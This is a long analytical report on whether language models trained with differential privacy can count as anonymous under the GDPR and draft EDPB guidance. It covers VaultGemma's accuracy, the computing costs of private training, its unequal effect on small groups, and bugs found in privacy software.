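A new attack might also succeed a year after the hospital honestly tested the model, found nothing and published it as anonymous. The CNIL wouldn't necessarily find fault if the hospital's analysis was thorough and well documented, the attack was unforeseeable and the hospital responded properly. The hospital would have to consider whether this was a data breach and, if the breach was likely to put patients at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The CNIL could also require it to retrain or withdraw the model. Even if the hospital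 shut down the website the same day, it couldn't recall copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

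## Whether a differential privacy guarantee makes a model anonymous

Suppose the hospital retrains its model, this time with DP-SGD, and wants to publish the weights as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB treats differential privacy as relevant evidence but leaves regulators to judge each model. Its draft Guidelines 02/2026 come closer to settling whether the weights are anonymous, because they include a test for whether an inference depends on one person's data, and differential privacy limits that dependence.

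### The model with and without John Smith

Under the draft's No Inference criterion, an inference about someone counts against anonymity only if it relies on the data in question and not on general knowledge. In paragraph 71, the EDPB gives three ways to check this. Ideally, the controller traces how someone would draw the inference. If the process is too opaque, as it usually is with a neural network, the controller can compare the result made from the full dataset with one made without the person's records. If it can do neither, perhaps because it has deleted the original data, it can try to show that general knowledge would have led to the same inference.

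In footnote 43, the EDPB puts the comparison into symbols. D is the original dataset, A is the anonymisation process and A(D) is the result. D′ is D without any data relating to a man called John Smith. The EDPB reasons that if an inference about him works the same way on A(D) and A(D′), it comes from data about the population at large, not from his data.

If A is a training procedure, A(D) and A(D′) are the two models that the definition of differential privacy compares. Neither the paragraph nor the footnote mentions differential privacy, and *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, points out that the guidelines don't explain when to use it. The match is therefore an interpretation that a regulator might not share.

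Suppose a model trained without John's notes would complete his name with the right diagnosis in 2% of training runs, because the illness is fairly common. If his notes are included and δ is negligible, the guarantee caps that chance at 2.2% for ε = 0.1, 5.4% for ε = 1, and 99.97% for ε = 8.

The hospital couldn't establish this by retraining once without John. Training is random, so two models can differ in what they output about him even if they were trained on identical data. The hospital would have to train many models with his notes and many without, then repeat this for each of the other 9,999 patients, whereas the proof covers every patient at once.

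The two tests differ on intermediate cases. The EDPB describes two clear outcomes, in which the inference either works only with John's data or works the same way without them, but any ε above 0 also allows something in between. Footnote 44, on the general-knowledge route, suggests judging such cases by whether the result leads to a "significantly different" belief about the person, one on which somebody could act. The EDPB doesn't say how large a difference must be to count as significant.

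### The argument for anonymity

A developer could build the following argument on these passages:

1. An inference about a person counts against anonymity only if it depends on that person's data.
2. Differential privacy limits how much any output can depend on those data.
3. If the limit is tight enough, the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant.
4. The unit of privacy covers all the data relating to each person.

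If all four statements are true, the model is anonymous. Each has exceptions, and the last is the hardest for a language model to satisfy.

### Inferences that don't depend on the person

The EDPB illustrates the first statement with the sentence "Green is a popular colour". Someone could infer from it that Connor likes green. That conclusion is personal data about Connor, but the sentence stays anonymous because the inference is based on the population at large. Differential privacy treats the case the same way, because if thousands of people answered a survey about colours, the guess about Connor would work equally well whether or not he was one of them.

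Older EU guidance was stricter. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, defined inference as the possibility "to deduce, with significant probability, the value of an attribute" from other attributes, as quoted in *Design and evaluation of a data anonymization pipeline to promote Open Science*. Read literally, this definition covers the guess about Connor and most medical patterns worth learning, and differential privacy prevents neither. The 2026 draft suits differential privacy much better. *Anonymisation After SRB* supports the change, arguing that anonymous training data would otherwise be a practically useless category.

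Small groups are a problem for the argument. In another of the EDPB's examples, every member of a team answers a staff survey, and their manager learns that nobody gave the company culture more than 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that each of them is critical. Suppose the team has eight members and one, Maria, had not answered. The other seven scores would still suggest that she is critical, so the manager could draw much of the same inference without her data. But the EDPB excuses only inferences about a "large group of people", and seven colleagues are too few to qualify.

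So the first statement is safe for a pattern across thousands of patients but not for one across only a few. A very small ε fixes this, because group privacy also limits what a model can learn from a few people together. At ε = 0.1 per person, the combined bound for the eight people on Maria's team is 0.8, and a model could hardly learn that they all agree. At ε = 1, the combined bound is 8, which is loose enough for a model to learn this.

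A chatbot can name the president of France only because its training data include pages about that person. A tight guarantee for every person would limit how much the model could depend on any one person's data, so the model would contain almost no information specific to any individual, even facts that nobody wants to hide. That is acceptable in a diagnosis model, but it would remove much of what people use a general-purpose chatbot for, so a chatbot's developer is unlikely to want a guarantee strong enough for this argument.

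An anonymous model can also produce personal data. If a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and the model suggests an addiction, the hospital holds new health data about that patient, and the GDPR applies to it.

### What the limit covers

The second statement is mathematical, and one of the EDPB's examples illustrates the limit. A company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total. According to an internal report, five of them form a team that costs €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000. Suppose the company caps each salary at €100,000 in the calculation and adds the standard noise for ε = 1 to both totals. The difference between the totals then has an error of about €200,000, and nobody can work out the sixth engineer's pay. But the totals are also too inaccurate to be useful, because six people are too few to average out the noise.

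If the hospital starts from Llama 3, its differential privacy guarantee leaves out the people whose web pages Meta used to train that model. The EDPB's test covers them too, so the hospital could protect its patients very well and still publish weights that contain someone else's email address.

Having added nothing about the stranger may well count in the hospital's favour if a regulator investigates, but it doesn't make the weights anonymous. For that, the hospital would have to train from scratch or start from an anonymous model.

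### How small is insignificant

No EU law or guidance sets a value of ε for "insignificant" risk, so a Finnish project on clinical trial data had to choose its own. According to *Utilization of anonymization techniques to create an external control arm*, Findata, the authority that regulates such data in Finland, requires k-anonymity with k = 5. The researchers used a method that combines k-anonymity with an ε and chose 3.46, from the middle of the recommended range. They estimated the maximum privacy risk at that value to be 0.39%. For ε values from 0.01 to 7, the calculated risk ranged from 0.012% to 11.77%, and the k = 5 requirement doesn't determine which of these risks is acceptable.

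The legal test also differs in kind from ε, because it concerns how likely identification is in reality, while ε limits how much a person's data can add to that likelihood. Suppose an insurer rejects applicants if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that they have an addiction. It knows that John was a patient at the hospital, and would put his chance at 10% from everything except his own notes. The insurer already knows he is in the data, so it wants to learn what his notes contain. Changing the notes means replacing his record, which counts as one removal and one addition under the add-or-remove rule, so the odds can move by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Keeping the insurer's estimate at or below 20% therefore requires an ε of about 0.4 or less.

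If the insurer had started at 19%, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.03. Even a tiny change can alter a decision that is already close, so no practical ε can rule out every effect on John. A regulator would have to accept that some changes are too small to matter, which the word "significantly" in footnote 44 allows.

The developer can fairly object that the proof assumes a far stronger attacker than the law does. The guarantee holds against someone who knows every other patient's notes and has unlimited computing power, whereas a regulator considers only means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. A model with ε = 1 may therefore be well within the legal limit, even though the proof allows a noticeable shift in the attacker's belief. For the same reason, a high ε doesn't prove that a model contains personal data.

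A regulator may still be wary of any method that relies on noise. In its discussion of linkage, the EDPB warns that noisy data "may leak information in unexpected ways", which makes it difficult to tell whether the inaccuracies are large enough. That is a fair warning about noise added by guesswork, but in differential privacy the amount of noise is calculated, and the developer would do well to document the calculation.

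### One correct salary among a thousand

In its salary example, the EDPB accepts a method that gets one employee's pay right, because nobody can tell whose.

A simple program can produce the same situation by picking one of 1,000 employees at random, publishing that person's real salary and inventing the other 999. Each employee's data affect the output with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the program satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Specialists would reject a δ this large because the program exposes somebody's salary every time it runs.

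On this point the draft is more lenient than good practice in differential privacy. This leniency applies only if nobody can check the answers, as someone could with a list of email addresses. A hospital that relies on the salary example should therefore consider how easily an outsider could confirm a diagnosis, for instance by asking a relative.

### A mathematical version of singling out

The computer scientists Cohen and Nissim connect differential privacy to the law with a mathematical proof in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019; journal version 2020). They start from singling out, the only means of identification that the GDPR mentions explicitly. In the attack they call predicate singling out, someone studies a published result and then writes a description that fits exactly one person in the original data.

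A guess can achieve this by luck. In a dataset of 365 random Americans, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person with a probability of about 37%, and the guesser needn't have seen anything. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare an attacker's success with a baseline. If a description fits a share w of the whole population, the chance that it fits exactly one of n people in a dataset is

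n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1)

The second example is a vegan concert pianist who was born on 15 March and speaks Dutch. Hardly anyone fits this description, so the baseline chance of singling someone out with it is close to zero. An attacker who writes descriptions this specific and singles someone out 10% of the time must have learned something from the published result, even though 10% is well below 37%.

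Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents such attacks. They treat singling out as a form of overfitting, since a description that fits one person in the data and almost nobody elsewhere must be tailored to the data. Under the replacement rule, they show that an attacker's chance of success is at most

n × (e^ε × w + δ)

For 10,000 patients and a description that fits one person in a billion, the baseline is 0.001%. If δ is one in ten billion, the attacker's chance is at most about 0.003% at ε = 1 and 3% at ε = 8. Even a loose guarantee can make singling out unlikely, as it can with extracting a long secret. But if δ were 0.00001, the limit would stay above 10% however small ε is.

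The theorem requires ε to stay bounded as the dataset grows and δ to shrink very quickly. Each person may have only one row, and the rows must be independent draws from the same population. Relatives in a hospital's records break the assumption of independence. The theorem also assumes that the attacker may know what the population looks like but nothing further about the people in the dataset, so it doesn't cover a neighbour with inside knowledge.

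k-anonymity fails the same test. Suppose a k-anonymous table describes a group of five patients in great detail but leaves out their birthdays. An attacker can take the group's description and add "born in the first 73 days of the year", which is true of one person in five. The longer description fits exactly one of the five patients with a probability of 41%, while the baseline for anything so specific is close to zero. The attack needs data with enough variety, and it works because k-anonymous tables keep as much detail as they can in order to stay useful.

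This contradicts the Working Party's 2014 opinion, which, as Cohen and Nissim report, concluded that singling out is no longer a risk with k-anonymity but "may not" be one with differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim know of no mathematical analysis behind that conclusion. Their own result also applies to l-diversity and t-closeness, the two refinements of k-anonymity that NIST suggests. Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation* that a tool must prevent predicate singling out to count as anonymising arbitrary personal data under the GDPR. That rules out k-anonymity as an all-purpose method, though a particular k-anonymous table may still be safe.

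Differential privacy passes Cohen and Nissim's test for singling out. Passing is necessary for anonymity but not sufficient, because people can also be identified through linkage and inference. The test also allows the release of one exact count, even though a modest number of exact counts about the same people can together let an attacker single someone out. Cohen and Nissim therefore suggest using the test to rule out methods and adding other requirements before approving any.

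*Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes a more basic mismatch. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, while the law treats anonymity as a property of data, often in a particular context. The John Smith comparison narrows this gap because it evaluates data by how the procedure behaves with and without one person. The mismatch even helps a hospital that wants to publish its model's weights. Because the guarantee holds in every context, the hospital doesn't have to predict who will download the weights or what else those people know.

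### A person who appears in twenty sequences

The comparison in footnote 43 removes all the data relating to John Smith. The EDPB's glossary likewise defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, even if spread over several rows of a table or several photos. Language model developers often protect a much smaller unit, such as one sequence of text.

Suppose 20 sequences mention the same woman and the developer protects each of them at ε = 2. By group privacy, the bound for her is ε = 40. The probability of an output could differ by a factor of more than 200 quadrillion depending on whether the sequences that mention her were used, so the guarantee gives her no meaningful protection. To give her a bound of ε = 1, the developer would have to protect each sequence at ε = 0.05.

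One remedy is to make each person the unit of privacy, which requires the developer to know which text is about whom. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why this is hard. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. If the developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question still reveals her divorce. If the developer deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, Bob's message to Charlie remains in a chat that Alice never took part in.

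Searching for Alice's name wouldn't solve the problem, because Bob could have written "she's getting a divorce". Removing duplicates wouldn't either, since people retell the same news in different words. Brown and colleagues found an email in the Enron corpus in which an employee gives his wife's social security number to a colleague. She didn't work there and had written none of the emails, so a guarantee for each author would have treated her number as her husband's data.

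Developers can't assume that widely shared information is harmless either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. If a model had learned from their emails, a guarantee for each journalist would have given the secret almost no protection, because the bound on what the model can reveal grows with every person who mentions it. Brown and colleagues would ideally like a guarantee for each secret, but someone would have to decide where each secret begins and ends, and differential privacy is attractive partly because it avoids such decisions.

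They conclude that developers should train only on text that its authors meant for the public. That goes further than the GDPR's test of anonymity, because they judge privacy by whether information stays in the setting where people shared it. They accept that training with differential privacy is better than training without it and suits data such as a person's search history, which rarely contains other people's secrets.

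The draft's glossary covers values "known to relate" to a person, but a developer would have a weak defence in arguing that perhaps nobody knows Bob's question about custody concerns Alice. In footnote 43, the EDPB removes all data relating to John Smith, whether or not the data is known to relate to him, and it writes elsewhere in the draft that information can relate to someone even if the link isn't readily apparent.

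The hospital is in a better position, because it can group its notes by patient number. A woman's illness might still appear in her own file and, as family history, in her sister's and her daughter's. If nobody appears in more than three files and the hospital trains at ε = 0.3 per file, each person's bound is 0.9. The hospital gets the figure of three from its search of free text, not from the proof, so a missed mention would make the bound wrong. No comparable search is realistic for scraped web pages, because a name may belong to hundreds of people and many mentions contain no name.

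### Passing without the guarantee

A model can be anonymous without differential privacy. Publishing the sentence "Green is a popular colour" exactly when green wins a vote isn't differentially private, because removing one person from a close vote could change the probability of publication from one to zero. The EDPB still calls the sentence anonymous because, in practice, nobody can learn anything about an individual voter from it.

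Small models have the best chance of being anonymous. Suppose the hospital fits a formula that predicts the length of a stay from age, ward and season. It could refit the formula 10,000 times, leaving out a different patient each time, and check that the predictions barely change. This would make the John Smith comparison directly for every patient. An attacker who knew the exact formula and the other 9,999 records might still work out the last one, but hardly anyone is reasonably likely to have that knowledge.

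The hospital could also anonymise the notes before training, since a model can't reveal details that were removed from its training data. But free text is hard to anonymise thoroughly.

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so a hospital without a guarantee has to rely on attacking the model to test a sample of patients. If it tests 300 patients chosen at random and finds no leak, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its patients are exposed. But if the hospital has 10,000 patients, 1% is 100 people, and the EDPB's standard requires protection for every patient. The hospital could start with the patients most at risk, such as those with rare diseases or many near-identical notes, but it would still depend on guessing correctly who they are.

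## What private training costs in accuracy, fairness and computing

Both the GDPR and the AI Act refer to the "state of the art" when they call for safeguards. Whether differential privacy qualifies depends partly on how good a model developers can train with it and what resources the training takes.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained entirely with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 in ten billion.

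Google used the 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles collected for an earlier model, Gemma 2. It packed short documents together into sequences and split long ones. A document could appear in the data up to seven times, and the privacy guarantee applies to each copy separately. By group privacy, the bound for a page with seven copies in seven sequences is ε = 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to about 1.2 million.

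The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training, based on a comparison with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. That estimate understates the gap on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scores well above VaultGemma despite having been trained on far less text. The comparison with Gemma 3 may overstate the accuracy lost to privacy, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

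Sinha and Mesnard's team also ran the usual extraction test on about a million samples of the training data, using 100-token passages. They detected no memorisation in the private model, even when they counted near-copies, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages.

Most of those passages probably occurred only once or a few times in the data. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. This fits the privacy guarantee, which weakens with each copy of a passage, though outsiders can't check how often each passage appeared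 in Google's data.

Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence. This is true of a random phone number, but less so of a common diagnosis. The model could already give that diagnosis a moderate probability, and a single sequence could raise it to a high one even at ε = 2.

### Noise, batch size, data and computing

Google chose VaultGemma's settings using scaling laws, which use a model's size, its data and the computing spent on it to predict how well it will learn. McKenna, Huang and colleagues derived these laws in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) by training BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 levels of noise. Sinha and Mesnard's team refined the method and predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%.

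The scaling laws centre on the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight after averaging over the batch. If the clipping limit is 1, the ratio is σ / B, where σ is the noise level and B is the number of examples in a batch.

For VaultGemma, σ was about 0.614 and B about 518,000, so the ratio σ/B was about 0.0000012. But the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, and with a billion weights it comes to about 0.04. The average of the clipped gradients can have a length of at most 1. With a batch of 1,024 and the same σ, the noise would have a length of about 19, far greater than the gradient's. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and adding weights increases the total noise.

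Larger batches eventually stop helping because each record takes part in more steps, so the developer needs a larger σ to keep the same ε. McKenna and colleagues found that increasing the batch size or ε alone soon brings little improvement, but that increasing both together keeps reducing the ratio. Increasing the batch size and the amount of data together also keeps reducing it.

They estimate the computing for a training run, in basic arithmetic operations, as

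6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

Training VaultGemma took 100,000 steps, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The model processed 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is about 53,000 per parameter. The usual recommendation for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, though developers often exceed it. The largest Gemma 2 model, for instance, was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or about 480 per parameter.

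With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary one. If a developer has text from 100 million people and wants ε = 1, using more than about 10²⁰ operations brings almost no improvement, and the best model at that point has 114 million parameters.

McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model well could take text from a billion people and an ε of about 10. Google trained a model of that size at ε = 2 by protecting sequences instead of people, since its 13 trillion tokens made nearly 13 billion sequences. Protecting each person's text as one unit would have left Google with far fewer units, so it would have needed more noise or a smaller model.

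### How far the gap had closed by late 2026

Private pretraining seems to have advanced little since VaultGemma. In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used it as their example in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, which suggests that nobody had released a clearly better privately pretrained model. They asked several models to write encyclopedia articles, then used software to split each article into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia.

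On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. GPT-2's training had ended before any of the articles existed. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 3 1B 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but is about twice its size, scored 6 to 11 points higher than VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, so it generates false claims about facts it didn't learn.

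The clearest progress in 2026 came from a narrower task, training models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that Google's current system trains faster and produces more accurate models than its previous one, with stronger privacy guarantees.

In the previous system, phones calculated their own updates to the model when they were available, and each phone could contribute only once in a set period, such as six days. Phones now upload encrypted training data, which Google processes inside protected hardware that is meant to stop its own staff from reading the data. Because all the data arrive before training begins, Google can plan for every phone to take part equally often, with its contributions as far apart as possible. This gives a better model for the same privacy loss. The new system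 improves training on a fixed set of contributions but doesn't supply the data that a large private language model would need.

### Fine-tuning a model that learned from the web

A developer can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by taking a model that someone else pretrained without privacy and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites a model trained privately from scratch that recognised 39.4% of photos in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, at ε = 8. A model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as accurate as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

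*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports "only modest drops in utility" from privately fine-tuning the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Developers can reduce these drops by freezing the original weights and training a small number of new ones, because training fewer weights adds less total noise. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) trained only 65,600 weights and got better results than LoRA, the usual way to do this, at every ε it tested.

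That study measured how well a model predicts the next word, a measure that can hide a loss of factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues found that their privately fine-tuned models often predicted text better than the non-private one but got fewer facts right. They fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that didn't exist when the model was first trained. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens.

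| Version of GPT-J-6B | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning added 0.9 points at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the score fell slightly, perhaps by chance. The private models kept their pretraining knowledge but learned few new facts. A hospital could therefore expect private fine-tuning to teach a model the style of its notes and the patterns common to thousands of patients, but probably not the details of a disease that few of them have.

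### Whether web data are free of privacy interests

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning was private, because it can still reveal what it memorised in pretraining. In their example, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chats at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. The model could still reveal the phone number of the man whose contact details Carlini's team extracted from GPT-2 in 2020, because the guarantee covers only the dataset the company chose to protect.

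He had published his number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included a long online conversation on sensitive political subjects, whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it. The fact that a page can be downloaded is weak evidence that the people on it agreed to its publication, and even weaker evidence that they agreed to its use in a chatbot.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the harm isn't only the original publisher's fault, because a model spreads the information much further. Similarly, someone who gathers a person's scattered details and posts them together does harm even if each was already public. Companies could explain the guarantee better, but people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and they would also have to know which of their data a company regards as public. Ordinary pretrained models leak in the same way, but their developers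 don't promote them as private.

The objection to the label is sound, and EU law supports it, since the GDPR covers personal data that anyone can read online. But private fine-tuning can still be useful. A hospital's patients get the full guarantee for their notes, and the hospital can describe it honestly by saying that it doesn't cover the base model. The hospital could also start from VaultGemma, as Sinha and Mesnard's team suggest for applications where the privacy of training data matters most. It would then have a guarantee for both pre-training and fine-tuning, but a much weaker model and only sequence-level protection for the web data.

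Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the published results carry over to sensitive data. In a popular test, researchers pretrain on ImageNet and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten categories all appear in ImageNet. Medical records may resemble web data much less. An updated version of their paper discusses later work in which private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results. This is encouraging for hospitals, but the study didn't include a model trained privately from scratch, so it can't show how much the pretraining helped.

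Their last concern is that the best pretrained models are too large for phones, so people have to send their data to a company's servers. Small models have improved since 2022, and the protected hardware Google uses for Gboard reduces what a company can see. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware still has security limitations.

### Why small groups lose the most accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using about 6,000 examples of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. When trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

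Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The model made large errors on these rare examples, which produced large gradients. Clipping cut those gradients to the same maximum size as all the others, which removed much of the correction the model needed, and noise then obscured part of what was left. With only clipping or only noise, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so the damage came mainly from the combination. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

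Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in tasks that affect people directly. A model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. Another model, which classified tweets as positive or negative, lost more on tweets in African-American English. A model that classified animals did well on reptiles despite having relatively few in its training data, so group size wasn't the only cause.

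Later researchers have tried to remove DP-SGD's unequal effect on accuracy, as in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure of this effect that a regulator could adopt. It compares how much accuracy each group loses under the private model relative to the best ordinary model. In the 2019 digit test, the accuracy loss was 20 points for the 8s and 1 point for the 2s, a gap of 19 points.

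Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 batches were tiny compared with VaultGemma's. Larger batches narrowed the gap in their own tests, though at a higher ε, so current methods may do better. But Ramesh and colleagues' 2026 results show that language models trained with noise still have trouble learning rare facts. They taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, at different frequencies. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. The dataset was small, which makes the noise more harmful, so the exact thresholds won't apply to every model.

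### A hiring model that must be both private and fair

Suppose a developer trains a hiring tool on 20,000 past applications, 1,000 of them from an ethnic minority. Without differential privacy, the tool shortlists 90% of suitable majority applicants and 86% of suitable minority applicants. With differential privacy at ε = 2 per applicant, it shortlists 88% and 74%. Private training gives every past applicant the same formal guarantee, but it widens the gap between the two groups from 4 percentage points to 14.

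To discover this, the developer needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which Article 4a of the AI Act allows it to use under strict conditions. Privacy noise hardly affects the measurement. If the test data include 100 suitable minority applicants, the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way from chance alone, far more than noise at ε = 1 would typically add. The conflict therefore arises mostly when training the model rather than when checking it for bias.

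The developer could try to correct this by giving the minority's applications more weight, for example by including each one four times. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the usual privacy calculation doesn't hold when some people count more than others. By group privacy, each minority applicant's bound would rise from ε = 2 to ε = 8, while everyone else's would stay at 2. The tool would become fairer to future minority applicants, but past ones would have a weaker privacy guarantee. The developer could add noise until everyone was back at ε = 2, but this would reduce accuracy again.

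Other remedies avoid this trade-off. The developer could use larger batches, start from a pretrained model or choose a model with fewer weights. It could also collect more applications from the minority, although that means holding more personal data. It should also train a version without DP-SGD, for internal use only, because otherwise it can't tell how much of the gap comes from DP-SGD and how much from past hiring decisions.

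If every private version still disadvantages the minority, the developer has good reason to accept a larger ε or to train without differential privacy. A tool that outputs only a score reveals less to an attacker than a chatbot does, and the developer can keep the weights secret and remove names and addresses before training. None of these measures would help a suitable applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects. The AI Act also does not excuse bias that results from protecting privacy.

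### What organisations have deployed

| Deployment | ε | Unit of privacy | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (2025) | 2 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | General language model with public weights |
| Gboard (2026 system) | Smaller than in Google's previous system, which measured privacy loss in another variant, zCDP | Everything one device contributes | Typing features on Android phones |
| US census (2020) | 19.61 | One person or housing unit | Population counts for drawing voting districts |

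VaultGemma has a low ε but the weakest unit of privacy protection. Gboard's unit, the device, is much closer to the individual, whom the GDPR protects, because most phones belong to one person. The census ε overstates the privacy loss because of how the Census Bureau converted it.

### Whether a regulator could call it the state of the art

A regulator could reasonably expect developers to use differentially private training for small models trained on many people's data. Google uses the method in a product, and the tools are available to others. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0 of Google's software library for private training in November 2025. A developer with only a few thousand records, or with small groups that the model must serve well, could still justify another choice, because the GDPR also takes account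 of cost and risk.

DP-SGD is mature enough for a regulator to expect developers to try it when fine-tuning on sensitive records. A hospital that rejects it should be able to produce a comparison of results with and without it on the hospital's own task, broken down by patient group. General statements about lost accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the loss is small for some tasks but cancels the benefit of fine-tuning for others. Ramesh and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to make DP-SGD compulsory for models that have to learn rare facts.

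On this evidence, private pretraining of the most capable models is not yet feasible. At VaultGemma's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 100 billion parameters would have to process about 5 quadrillion tokens and would need 10,000 times as much computing as VaultGemma. Even then, the privacy guarantee would cover each sequence of text rather than each person. A regulator could more reasonably ask developers of these models to remove duplicates from their web data and to use differential privacy when they fine-tune on users' conversations, where they know which text came from which user.

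## How a developer could show that its training protected privacy

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles. If a hospital publishes a model as anonymous and its evidence leaves doubt about that, the doubt counts against the hospital. In the United States, the FTC would have to prove that a privacy claim was deceptive, though it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them in advertising.

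Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 patients' notes with DP-SGD and reports ε = 2 per patient. It could offer four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the hospital can establish with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The training method, as written down, satisfies ε = 2 against any attacker | Whether the software follows the method |
| Privacy audit of the software | ε is at least some value, so any claim below that value is false | Whether ε is at most 2 |
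| Attacks on the finished model | Certain data leak, if an attack succeeds | Whether anything leaks, if every attack fails |
| Documents | What the hospital says it did, with which data and why | Whether the records are accurate |

Only the proof gives an upper limit on how much the model can leak, and that limit holds only if the hospital trained the model the way the proof assumes.

### When the software doesn't match the proof

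In 2022, researchers released a private training method called Backpropagation Clipping, with its code. A model trained with it recognised 98.9% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, and the researchers claimed an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 0.00001. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested the code and showed that its ε had to be above 2.79.

The cause was that the code averaged the error over a batch before clipping, but calculated the noise as if the averaging came afterwards. With 4,096 images in a batch, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers acknowledged the mistake and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private training projects with very similar errors. They suggest a simple check, which the faulty code failed. If the code assumes that one example can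 change a batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples can't be longer than B × s.

Such bugs are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) built a tool that runs a program twice with the same random choices, on datasets that differ by one record. The tool checks that steps that shouldn't depend on the data give the same result in both runs, and that the input to each noise step changes no more than the program assumes. They tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. In MOSTLY AI's synthetic data generator, two steps could each use up the full ε while the program counted only one. In the Synthcity library, one combination of settings reduced the noise to zero.

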